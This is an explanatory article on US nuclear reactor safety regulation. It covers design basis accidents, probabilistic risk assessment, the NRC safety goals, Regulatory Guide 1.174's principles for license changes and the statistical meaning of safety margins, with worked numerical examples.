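# Safety margins as a requirement independent of probabilistic risk targets

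## Safety limits and risk estimates in reactor regulation

A nuclear power plant in the United States runs under a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rules, commitments and safety analyses that support the license are called the plant's licensing basis. An owner who wants to raise the reactor's power, or to test certain valves less often, may need the NRC to approve a change to that basis, through a license amendment or an exemption from a rule. Under the NRC staff's guide to such requests, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the changed plant must keep sufficient safety margins and defense in depth even if the calculated rise in risk is small. Safety margins are, roughly, the room between the conditions the plant may run in and the onset of damage. Defense in depth means several successive layers of protection, so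 that safety does not depend on any one of them.

Those two requirements come from two methods of judging whether a reactor is safe, one about twenty years older than the other. Regulators still use the older method alongside the newer one, and the two can give conflicting results.

### Design basis accidents

The older method, which regulators call the deterministic approach, dates from a time when nobody could calculate the probability of a reactor accident. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed its first plants case by case, largely on the judgement of its staff, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). The NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that where engineers could not estimate a probability, they made assumptions pessimistic enough to cover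 the real accident.

Deterministic safety analysis begins with a short list of prescribed accidents, the design basis accidents, such as a sudden break in a large coolant pipe. Each should be at least as demanding as the similar accidents it represents. Engineers then calculate how the plant would respond under pessimistic assumptions. For the pipe break, they might assume that one emergency cooling system fails to start, that the reactor was running slightly above its rated power, and that the fuel gives off more heat than it probably would. The calculation yields a curve for each safety variable, a measurable quantity that shows how close a barrier is to failing. One such variable is the temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that enclose the fuel. Its peak must stay under a safety limit, which is set below the temperature at which damage begins. Regulators leave that gap because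 nobody knows exactly where damage starts, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) explains. A plant passes if every variable stays under its limit in every accident on the list.

Probability enters design basis analysis mostly through the choice of which accidents to analyse. Regulators left out a rupture of the reactor vessel, for example, because they considered it too improbable. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) cites this judgement as an example of probability being used in a supposedly deterministic method. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) divides the question of risk into what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Design basis analysis explicitly addresses what can go wrong and what the consequences are, but leaves likelihood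 to judgement.

Commissioner McGaffigan, who edited a draft of that white paper using material from the NRC's expert advisory committee, described the old approach's main strength as caution, the habit of asking "what if we are wrong". Its main weakness, in his edits, was that it could not measure how much any pump, valve or operator action contributed to risk. Two plants can both pass even if their expected rates of core damage differ greatly, and the analysis would not show the difference.

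### Adding up accident frequencies

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) focuses on how likely accidents are. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, offered the first PRA method for light-water reactors, the common water-cooled type. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, both major investigations urged the NRC to use such studies more widely. Analysts list as many initiating events as they can identify, estimate how often each one happens, and follow each through an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. They aim for realistic values where the older method requires pessimistic ones.

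A small tree with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years. Two diesel generators should start and power the cooling pumps. Each diesel fails one time in twenty, so if the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 400. But contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable both diesels at once, which is called a common-cause failure, so the analysts put the chance of losing both at one in 100. If that happens, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and fails one time in twenty. The containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, fails early in one of every ten core damage accidents. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed the same one-in-ten figure as the highest acceptable chance of a large release once a core has melted.

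| What follows the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | No damage |
| Both diesels fail; the crew restores power in time | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00095 | No damage |
| Both diesels fail; the crew is too late; containment holds | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.000045 | Core damage |
| Both diesels fail; the crew is too late; containment fails early | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.000005 | Core damage and a large early release |

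Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The bottom two rows end in core damage, so this tree contributes 0.00005 to CDF, or one accident in 20,000 years. Large early release frequency (LERF) covers large releases that happen before people living close to the plant can effectively evacuate, so that some of them might suffer early health effects. Only the bottom row ends in such a release, so the tree contributes 0.000005 to LERF.

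A real PRA has many such trees, and analysts add up their results. If a second tree, for pipe breaks, contributed 0.00001 to CDF and 0.000001 to LERF, the plant's totals would be 0.00006 and 0.000006. The breakdown is as useful as the total because it lets the owner compare the effects of possible improvements, which design basis analysis could not do. Halving the chance that both diesels fail would cut this plant's CDF by more than 40 percent, while preventing all core damage from pipe breaks would cut it by only a sixth.

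### The 1986 safety goals

A CDF of 0.00006 means little without a standard for how much risk is acceptable. In 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert committee mentioned above, recommended that the NRC consider numerical goals. In 1986, after several drafts, the Commission adopted two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing means.

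The Commission added two numerical objectives to gauge whether plants met its safety goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance for advanced reactors expresses these limits as yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. Since each limit is 0.1 percent of the background risk, these figures imply that the average American's yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000 of dying in an accident and 1 in 500 of dying of cancer.

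Neither objective mentions core damage, so testing a plant against them directly requires analysts to trace radioactive material out of the containment and estimate who would receive what dose. The ACRS considered this impractical as a routine check on individual plants, and the NRC spent about a decade looking for simpler substitutes. The first was a guideline that a large release should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The staff gave up trying to define "large release" in 1993, after finding that at such a low frequency any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

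Two benchmarks survived. One is a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 per year, which the Commission dropped from its final 1986 policy but called "very useful" in 1990. The other is a large early release frequency (LERF) of 1 in 100,000 per year. The NRC uses CDF as a proxy for the risk of cancer death and LERF as a proxy for the risk of early death. A LERF of 1 in 100,000 keeps the risk of early death within its objective only if a large early release would kill, on average, no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. Likewise, a CDF of 1 in 10,000 keeps the risk of cancer death within its objective only if a core damage accident would eventually cause fatal cancer, on average, in no more than 1 in 50 of the people within ten miles. The hypothetical plant, with a CDF of 0.00006 and a LERF of 0.000006, would meet both benchmarks.

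The NRC's quantitative safety goals cover deaths but not land contamination. NRC staff raised this omission in 1997, using Chernobyl as their example, but the Commission never added a goal for it. The Commission intended the goals for judging its regulations in general, and in 1990 it said that the results of probabilistic risk assessment were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

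### Three kinds of uncertainty

The 2017 revision of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) distinguishes parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values that analysts enter into a model. In the tree above, the chance of losing both diesels was 0.01. If the true figure is 0.03, the tree's contribution to CDF rises to 0.00015 and exceeds the benchmark by itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of how the industry uses these studies, cites a real example, the backup shutdown system in reactors built by General Electric, which looked highly reliable on paper but proved much less so in operation. Analysts can at least show this uncertainty openly by entering a range instead of a single value, repeating the calculation many times and reporting the spread.

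Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations describe what would physically happen. In 1986 the Commission listed how heavily a core melt would load the containment among the questions on which it lacked direct experience, since severe accidents are so rare. Analysts can run competing models and compare the results, which can differ widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was first calculated to be about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, a plant with the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. Recalculation reduced the ratio to two. A revision that large suggests that much of the original gap came from the analysis, although sister plants can also differ in ways that matter.

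Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model leaves out. The tree above has a branch for a crew that fails to restore power but none for an operator who misreads the instruments and shuts off a working cooling pump, so that error adds nothing to the total. Engineers call this an error of commission. In 1995 the NRC conceded that PRA methods for such errors, and for management's influence on how people perform, were not fully developed.

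Completeness uncertainty is therefore hard to estimate. Analysts can vary an uncertain failure rate or compare a doubtful model with a rival. They can sometimes also argue for an upper bound on the risk from a known omission, such as sabotage, which the Commission left out of its 1983 trial goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. But they cannot estimate a frequency, or even a range, for an accident that nobody has thought of. Operating experience provides limited help because core damage accidents are rare. A hundred reactors, each with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 a year, would together be expected to have about one such accident in a century, so an overlooked cause that doubled the true figure could go unnoticed for decades.

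In 1987, the ACRS told the NRC to build sufficient margins into its regulations because of what it called "inevitable incompleteness" and the other weaknesses of risk analysis. In his edits to the white paper, McGaffigan similarly named incompleteness as the principal weakness of PRA and proposed defense in depth as a remedy where uncertainty is too large for a decision. The NRC also recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action. These may eventually uncover an omission, but a regulator cannot use them to determine today how much risk is missing from the total.

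### The 1995 policy statement

The NRC published an improved risk study of five plants in 1991. By the mid-1990s most plant owners had also carried out probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), of varying quality, after the agency asked them to look for weaknesses in their plants. In December 1994 the Commission published a draft policy on the use of PRA. It received 17 letters, most of them in favor, and issued the final statement in August 1995.

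In its policy statement on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the NRC said that PRA use should increase in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, in a way that complemented the deterministic approach and supported defense in depth. PRA should help reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing requirements and, where appropriate, support new ones. The studies should be as realistic as practicable, and their data should be open to public review. The NRC would use the safety goals, with due regard for uncertainty, to help decide whether plants in general needed new requirements. Owners still had to obey every existing rule until the NRC changed it.

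In letters about the draft, one commenter thought it leaned toward deregulation, while another feared that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would add a layer of rules on top of the old ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it did not intend to replace defense in depth with PRA, and that PRA could justify both removing requirements and adding them.

That answer does not address the harder problem of accidents that a PRA leaves out. The same statement describes how earlier regulators, aware that their knowledge was limited, had imposed what they hoped were conservative requirements. Some of that conservatism was meant to cover accidents nobody had foreseen. If a requirement was aimed only at risks in the PRA's model, it is fair to call it unnecessary when the PRA shows that it does little to reduce them. But a PRA cannot show that a requirement does little against accidents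 outside the model, and those accidents were part of the reason for having it.

A reactor with a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per year, one-tenth of the benchmark, would meet the large early release frequency (LERF) benchmark of 1 in 100,000 even if its containment failed early in every core damage accident. Judged by those two figures, most of the containment's strength is unnecessary conservatism, but under defense in depth it is there in case the CDF estimate is wrong. In 1993, the ACRS favored a separate objective for containment so that a plant would not end up with "great core protection but marginal containment performance".

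The NRC's PRA policy statement gave no test for distinguishing conservatism a plant could spare from conservatism it might later need. When a commenter complained that the policy lacked consistent criteria for accepting PRA results, the NRC replied that it would develop them while implementing the policy. It had not revised the statement by 2021, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021), so the criteria had to come from elsewhere.

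## What Regulatory Guide 1.174 requires beyond an acceptable risk figure

NRC staff published those criteria in July 1998 in the first edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers license changes. The guide applies to owners of light-water reactors who need approval for a change and choose to support the request with a PRA.

### Editions since 1998

The staff published a draft in June 1997, held a three-day workshop in August and received about 40 sets of written comments, many of them from electric utilities and reactor vendors. Some commenters thought that a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year was too strict as a guideline. Others argued that a PRA inherently accounts for uncertainty, so treating it separately would only confuse the decision. The staff kept the figure and replied in the NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998) that a PRA accounts only for the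 uncertainties that analysts have modeled, and that owners must address the others separately.

The staff revised the guide in November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018. The 2018 edition, Revision 3, was still the latest in February 2026, according to *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, the NRC's online list of reactor guides. Most of the 2018 changes concerned defense in depth. The Commission had told the staff in 2011, and again in 2016, to describe defense in depth in precise language so that everyone would interpret it the same way. The guide's five central principles are the same as in the 2011 edition.

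Revision 3 may not last much longer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and guidance documents. The final versions are due within 18 months of the order, by November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. One result so far is a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which was open for public comment until 31 August 2026, according to NRC meeting slides (2026). In the NRC's announcement, Chairman Ho Nieh said that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The phrase "unnecessary conservatism" echoes the 1995 policy statement.

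### The five principles

Under the guide, a change to the licensing basis should satisfy five principles:

1. The changed plant meets current regulations, unless the owner explicitly asks for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth.
3. The change maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the Commission's safety goals.
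5. The owner monitors the effects of the change by measuring performance.

The risk figure demonstrates Principle 4, so an owner who has shown that CDF and LERF would barely rise still has to address the other four principles. The NRC staff writes of the various engineering and risk analyses that "None of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself", and adds that the PRA's numerical results should not be the only basis for the decision.

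A PRA can still help with the other principles, and the staff encourages owners to use it that way. For instance, an owner can compare CDF with LERF to see how much a plant relies on preventing core damage and how much on containing it, which bears on defense in depth. But the staff does not want risk results to be the only basis for concluding that the layers of protection remain in balance, because models leave out failure modes that nobody has identified. The PRA has a smaller role for safety margins, which engineers mostly assess with traditional calculations that do not quantify risk.

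Principle 5 calls for monitoring after a change is approved. If a plant owner uses a PRA to justify testing certain valves less often, the owner should track how often they fail, since a failure rate higher than the analysts assumed would undermine the case for the change. The monitoring has to detect a decline in valve performance long before it could affect public health.

The staff describes the whole process as "integrated decisionmaking". Integration means that reviewers look at the analyses together, so that an engineer judging a smaller pressure margin also knows which accidents rank as important in the PRA. A very good result on one principle cannot make up for a poor result on another, because the guide calls for the owner to evaluate the change in a way that ensures that all the principles are satisfied.

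### How much the risk may rise

For Principle 4, the staff considers both the size of the increase in risk and the plant's total risk. Each guideline value for large early release frequency (LERF) is one-tenth of the corresponding value for core damage frequency (CDF).

| Increase in CDF per year | Increase in LERF per year | Treatment of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Very small. The staff considers the change even if the owner has not calculated the plant's totals |
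| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | The staff considers the change only if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in a million | The staff would not normally consider the change |

A change has to pass on both measures. One that clearly lowers CDF and LERF satisfies Principle 4 without further calculation of the totals.

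The hypothetical plant described earlier had a CDF of 0.00006, or 60 in a million. The staff would consider a change that added 5 in a million, which would bring the CDF to 65 in a million, well below the benchmark of 100 in a million. They would not normally consider a change that added 20 in a million because the increase is too large, even though the CDF would still be below the benchmark at 80 in a million. The owner therefore could not normally raise the plant's CDF to the benchmark in a single change.

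Many small changes could have the same effect. Twenty changes that each added 0.9 in a million would individually count as very small, but together they would add 18 in a million. A single proposal to add that much would fall in the bottom row of the table. The staff therefore expects the decision process to track the cumulative effect of past changes.

Owners may also combine several changes into one request and count the net effect, but the NRC staff restricts what they can offset. A request with a favorable net figure can therefore still be unacceptable on risk grounds alone. Owners should not use a lower risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from fairly likely ones, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, even if both involve the same safety function. The combined changes also should not turn a minor contributor to risk into a significant one.

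The top row of the table was a concession to the commenters of 1997. They wanted plants with a CDF above 1 in 10,000 to be allowed small increases and complained that the staff demanded too much paperwork for trivial changes. The staff agreed to consider very small increases without a detailed assessment of the plant's total CDF. However, if there are signs that the total is considerably above 1 in 10,000, such as a worrying operating history, the owner should focus on finding ways to lower it.

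The upper limit on CDF increases comes from the agency's guidelines for deciding whether to impose new requirements on plants that already have licenses. Under those guidelines, a safety issue is too minor to justify analyzing a new requirement if fixing it would lower CDF by less than 1 in 100,000 per year, assuming that the plant has a reasonable ability to contain an accident. The staff adopted that cutoff as the most that an owner could normally add to CDF.

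The LERF benchmark of 1 in 100,000 is based on the five-plant risk study of 1991. The risks at all five plants were well below the Commission's health objectives. The NRC staff scaled up the results until the risk of early death just met its objective, and allowed for accidents during shutdown and, in some cases, for external events that the study had not analyzed. For the plants closest to the objective, the corresponding LERF was about 1 in 100,000. The staff judged that differences between sites were too small to need separate values, so every plant has the same benchmark.

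### Why the boundaries are indicative

In the guide's charts, darker shading means a request will get closer technical and management review. The staff calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry". The staff wants to keep its discretion and does not think a PRA is accurate enough to show which side of a line a plant is on.

Part of the inaccuracy comes from simplification. Pipe breaks can be any size, but analysts sort them into a few groups and treat every break in a group as the most demanding one. They may assume that a pump fails as soon as it is needed, when it would really run for some hours first. Some simplifications overstate the risk and others understate it, and the balance differs between parts of the model. Analysts usually use rougher and more pessimistic methods for minor contributors to risk than for major ones, so the estimates they add together for fires, floods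 and equipment failures may differ considerably in quality.

The staff compares mean values, which are averages weighted by probability, with the guidelines. Suppose analysts think a change is equally likely to add 0.4 in a million or 2 in a million to CDF. The mean is 1.2 in a million, so the change falls just outside the very small category, although there is an even chance that the true increase lies well inside it. An analyst who gave the lower figure a 60% probability would get a mean of 1.04 in a million, still outside the category, while a 70% probability would give 0.88, which is inside it. These probabilities are matters of judgement, so it would be odd to decide a request on the second decimal place of the mean.

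The mean risk estimate accounts for uncertainty in the inputs and for any alternative models the analysts included. For other model uncertainties, the plant owner should rerun the calculation with reasonable alternative assumptions, or explain why those assumptions do not apply, and show that the change generally stays in the same region of the acceptance guidelines.

Some contributors to risk may be missing from the PRA. If analysts know how to study them, as with accidents during shutdown, the NRC staff lets the owner extend the PRA or argue that they would not matter. The argument has to be stronger the closer the calculated CDF is to the benchmark. If a PRA without shutdown accidents gives a CDF of 60 in a million, those accidents could contribute almost 40 in a million before the plant reached the benchmark. If it gives 95, they could contribute less than 5, and the staff may want a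 calculation. An owner can sometimes avoid the problem by designing the change so that it does not affect the operating modes that the PRA leaves out.

Blurry boundaries can also help the owner. An owner whose risk increase falls in the range that the staff would not normally consider may argue that the analysts used pessimistic methods, or that the change has benefits the PRA does not count. The staff then has to look for drawbacks the PRA does not count, such as more work for the operators. This flexibility applies to judging whether a risk increase is small, and the owner must still address safety margins separately.

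### The two-part test for safety margins

The guide's test for sufficient margins has two parts. First, the plant must still meet the relevant engineering codes and standards, such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels, or alternatives that the NRC has approved. Second, the results of the plant's safety analyses must still fall within the limits set by the acceptance criteria in its licensing basis. If they do not, the owner can propose revised criteria, but these must leave enough margin to account for uncertainty in the analysis and the data.

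The guide contains little else on safety margins. The test takes up one sentence, after a short paragraph that lets the owner choose the analysis and allows equivalent guidelines. The preceding guidance on defense in depth runs to about ten pages and covers seven considerations. The imbalance reflects the Commission's instructions of 2011 and 2016, which concerned defense in depth. The NRC's notice of the 2018 revision mentions changes to the discussion of uncertainty, the risk charts and the treatment of new reactors, but none to the margin test.

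The test is short partly because it relies on earlier decisions. Committees of engineers have already written codes that set how much more than its expected load a pressure vessel should withstand, and earlier reviewers accepted the limits in each plant's safety analyses. If a change meets those codes and limits, reviewers don't have to decide again how much margin is sufficient. A plant whose calculated pressure rises from 80 percent of its limit to 99 percent passes the second part of the test just as a plant whose pressure stays at 80 percent does, because both still meet the limit.

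Once an owner proposes to revise a limit, reviewers can no longer judge the margin by the existing one. The guide sets no minimum margin in degrees or kilopascals and no required level of confidence. The owner has to identify how far the calculation and its data could be wrong and show that the new limit leaves at least that much room. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the owner has done so, whereas for risk increases they would start from the same numbers.

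### Why the policy is stricter than it had to be

The guide describes a more permissive policy that the NRC could have adopted. US law distinguishes adequate protection, the level of public safety that the NRC must reasonably assure regardless of cost, from further improvements, which must be worth their cost. The more permissive policy would have guaranteed adequate protection and let owners drop any other measure that did little to reduce overall risk or whose continuing cost outweighed its safety benefit. A good PRA could then have justified removing many such measures.

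The NRC staff instead chose "a more restrictive policy", which permits only small increases in risk, and only where there is reasonable assurance that sufficient defense in depth and margins remain. The staff chose this policy because of uncertainty and because safety issues keep emerging in the design, construction and operation of reactors, even though the industry is mature. It therefore concludes that reactors should routinely operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", and cites the benchmarks derived from the safety goals as an example.

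"Margin" in that phrase means the plant's overall level of safety compared with the legal minimum, whereas Principle 3 is about particular limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature. The stated reasons support caution in general, but they do not explain why some of it should take the form of engineering margins instead of, say, a CDF benchmark ten times stricter. The second reason comes closest. If new safety issues keep turning up, then past PRAs left them out, and comparing those PRAs' results with a stricter benchmark would not have corrected the omission.

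The reasoning in the NRC's 2011 edition is almost word for word the same. In 2018 the staff added only that the prudent margin is meant to give reasonable assurance that adequate protection will continue. The staff also expects owners to use risk analysis for more than eliminating requirements they dislike. If an owner's analysis reveals a weak point, the owner should consider strengthening it. If a requested change would raise risk, its benefits should be in proportion to the increase.

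### A worked license change

A change can have a very small effect on risk and still fail on margins. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant wants to run the reactor at 2 percent higher power. The fuel would then give off slightly more heat after a shutdown, so if the plant lost outside power and both diesels, the crew would have a little less time to restore electricity. Analysts raise their estimate of the chance that the crew is too late from 5 percent to 5.05 percent. The plant loses all its power once in 1,000 years (0.1 × 0.01), so the change adds 0.001 × 0.0005 to CDF, or 5 in 10 million per year. The containment fails early in one of every ten such accidents, so LERF rises by 5 in 100 million per year. Both increases are half the guide's limits for a very small change.

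The higher power also affects a design basis accident. If a large coolant pipe broke, more energy would escape into the containment and raise the pressure there further. The plant's safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant and the analyses behind its license, limits the calculated peak pressure to 300 kilopascals. The change raises the calculated peak from 291 to 309 kilopascals, 3 percent over the limit. No regulation sets this limit. The containment's design pressure under the applicable engineering code is 350 kilopascals, so the plant still meets the code.

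The PRA's analysts estimate that the containment would hold up to about 700 kilopascals, so their estimate of how often it fails is the same whether a pipe break produces 291 or 309 kilopascals.

| Principle | Finding | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulations | No regulation sets the 300-kilopascal limit, and the plant complies with all the others | Yes |
| 2. Defense in depth | The owner's review finds no significant weakening of any layer | Yes |
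| 3. Safety margins | The plant meets the code, but the pressure exceeds the limit in the safety analysis report and the owner has not justified a new one | No |
| 4. Small risk increase | CDF rises by 5 in 10 million and LERF by 5 in 100 million | Yes |
| 5. Monitoring | The owner will track diesel failures and how quickly crews restore power in drills | Yes |

Under the guide, the request is not ready for approval, and a better risk figure would not change that. Even if the owner installed a third diesel and CDF went down, the calculated pressure after a pipe break would still be 309 kilopascals.

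The simplest remedy is to request a smaller power increase. The 2 percent increase raised the pressure by 18 kilopascals, but the plant had only 9 to spare. If pressure rises in proportion to power, an increase of just under 1 percent would keep the plant within its limit. Alternatively, the owner could keep the full increase and add cooling equipment to lower the peak pressure.

A second possibility is to calculate the peak pressure more accurately. An older computer model may be more pessimistic than anyone intended, and a newer one might lower the calculated peak from 309 to 295 kilopascals. But Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that replacing the method described in the safety analysis report can itself require a license amendment. The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let owners make some of these replacements without prior approval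 if they use an NRC-approved program for checking models and quantifying their uncertainty. A new calculation doesn't change the containment itself, so the value of this remedy depends on the evidence for the new model.

The owner can also propose a higher limit, which the second part of the margin test allows. Suppose comparisons with experiments show that the calculation, including its input data, could understate the pressure by up to 6 percent. With a new limit of 325 kilopascals, a calculated pressure at the limit could mean a true pressure of about 345, still below the design pressure of 350. With a limit of 335, the true pressure could reach 355. The owner therefore has a reasonable case for 325, which would accommodate the full power increase, but no case for 335 on this evidence. The staff might still question whether the experiments are similar enough to a real pipe break to support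 the 6 percent figure, and they could not settle that question with the PRA result.

If a regulation had set the 300-kilopascal limit, the request would also have failed Principle 1, so the owner would have needed an exemption as well. According to Power Magazine, the 2026 proposal would change this too, by letting owners propose alternatives, including risk-informed ones, to fixed numerical limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure without an exemption. The proposal would also let owners use CDF and LERF results when deciding which plant changes need prior approval, but they would have to consider defense in depth and safety margins as well.

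## What a safety margin is

The containment in the last example had a calculated peak pressure of 291 kilopascals before the change, a limit of 300, a design pressure of 350 and an estimated strength of about 700. An engineer could call the gap between any two of those numbers a "margin". Reviewers can apply the two-part test in Regulatory Guide 1.174 without deciding which gap is the margin, but anyone who asks whether a plant has enough margin has to specify which gap they mean.

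In its 2007 report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes two meanings of "safety margin". Civil engineers compare the range of loads a structure may face with the range it might withstand. Nuclear engineers set a limit below the point where damage begins and keep the plant under it. The agency calls the civil engineers' quantity "margin to damage" and uses "safety margin" only for the nuclear meaning.

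### Load and strength

Neither the load on a structure nor its strength is a single number. Traffic and wind on a bridge vary from day to day, and two bridges built to the same drawings differ in their steel and welds. An engineer who knows how both quantities vary can calculate:

margin to damage = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. If load and strength vary independently, the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The margin is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure.

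If load and strength both follow a normal distribution, this number alone determines the probability of failure, which is about 2 in 100 for a margin of 2, about 1 in 1,000 for a margin of 3, and about 3 in 100,000 for a margin of 4. For other distributions, the engineer has to work out how much the load and strength curves overlap. The overlap depends partly on how much of the spread comes from the load, which engineers express as the "loading roughness", the load's standard deviation divided by the same square root.

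Nuclear regulators rarely have the strength curve for a barrier, because engineers would have to test the barrier to destruction many times for each way it can fail. That is feasible for bolts, but the agency describes such data for fuel and containments as prohibitively expensive. A limit is also easier to inspect. A reviewer can check whether a calculated temperature is below a fixed value, whereas a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 depends on the extreme ends of two curves, where there is almost no data.

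### The 1204 °C limit

Nuclear regulators use a safety limit instead of a strength curve, and set it low enough that a barrier has a negligible chance of failing below it. The standard example is the 1204 °C (2200 °F) limit on peak fuel cladding temperature after a loss of coolant. It dates from a 1974 US rule and was still in force in 2007, when the agency used it to explain the concept.

The limit keeps the cladding from becoming brittle. Cladding is a zirconium alloy that reacts with hot steam, takes up oxygen and becomes brittle as a result. Brittle tubes can shatter when cold emergency water reaches them, and the debris can block the flow of water through the core. Another limit caps oxidation at 17 percent of the cladding's thickness, because the damage depends on how long the metal stays hot as well as on its peak temperature.

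Regulators ultimately care about radioactive releases, but they regulate the temperature of a metal tube. Engineers can calculate that temperature with some confidence, while the breakup of a damaged core is much harder to predict. The agency calls this substitution "decoupling". A regulator may make several such substitutions between a radiation dose and a temperature, and can add some caution at each one.

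At some temperature above 1204 °C, oxidation becomes autocatalytic, meaning that heat from the reaction speeds up the reaction. At a still higher temperature, the fuel would release significant amounts of radioactive material. The gap between the 1204 °C limit and these two temperatures leaves room for unknown phenomena. If steam attacks the cladding in a way nobody has studied, damage might begin at a lower temperature than engineers expect but still above the limit. The agency recommends a larger gap where data are scarce and where the variable matters more to safety, but it gives no formula, so engineers must judge how large to make it.

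There may be more room below the limit. In the United States, Appendix K to the reactor regulations prescribes pessimistic methods for calculating the peak temperature, so if they give 1150 °C, the true peak is probably lower. An owner can give up some of this room by switching to a more realistic calculation, without changing the gap above the 1204 °C limit.

### The same accident measured both ways

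An example with invented numbers shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose that after a certain pipe break, the peak cladding temperature has a mean of 1000 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C. The temperature at which the cladding fails has a mean of 1400 °C and a standard deviation of 80 °C, and both temperatures are normally distributed. The means differ by 400 °C, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(60² + 80²), or 100 °C. The margin to damage is therefore 400 ÷ 100, or 4, and the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

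A regulator who does not know the strength curve can still ask how often the temperature would pass 1204 °C. That is 204 degrees above the mean, or 3.4 standard deviations, which gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000. This is the exceedance probability, the chance that a safety variable passes its limit once a particular accident has begun. Here it is about ten times the probability of failure. Out of a million such accidents, the expected results are:

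| Peak temperature | Cladding holds | Cladding fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1204 °C or less | 999,636 | 27 |
| More than 1204 °C | 332 | 5 |

All 337 accidents in the bottom row count as failures in the exceedance probability, although the cladding would survive in 332 of them. Most of these accidents pass the limit by only a few degrees, and typical cladding would hold for nearly 200 degrees more. The exceedance probability is therefore much higher than the true probability of failure, which comes from the 32 accidents in the right-hand column.

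In addition, 27 of those 32 failures happen below the 1204 °C limit, because the cladding is unusually weak. With these numbers, about 7 in 1,000 tubes would fail at or below the limit, enough that a regulator who knew this strength curve would probably want a lower one.

The exceedance probability does not depend on the strength curve at all, so it stays the same however much the cladding varies:

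| Standard deviation of strength | Margin to damage | Probability of failure | Probability of passing 1204 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 5.5 | 1 in 70 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| 80 °C | 4.0 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 150 °C | 2.5 | 7 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

In the top row the limit is very cautious. In the bottom row, treating 1204 °C as the point of failure understates the danger about twentyfold. The exceedance probability is therefore a cautious estimate of the probability of failure only if regulators have set the limit well below the onset of damage. To do that, they need some idea of where damage begins, even if they cannot draw the whole curve. The agency accepts that for some barriers the onset might be too uncertain for any workable limit, but considers that the barriers of existing light-water reactors do not have this problem.

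### Safety factors, pessimistic assumptions and unused room

A safety factor is a ratio, usually of strength to expected load. A vessel that bursts at 600 kilopascals on average and carries 300 on average has a safety factor of 2. If the standard deviations are 40 for strength and 30 for load, the margin to damage is 6 and the vessel has about a one in a billion chance of bursting. If the standard deviations are instead 160 and 120, the margin is 1.5 and the chance is about 7 in 100. The safety factor is 2 in both cases because it ignores the spread. Ratios also work badly for temperatures because they depend on the scale. The ratio of 1400 °C to 1000 °C is 1.4 in degrees Celsius but 1.31 in kelvin.

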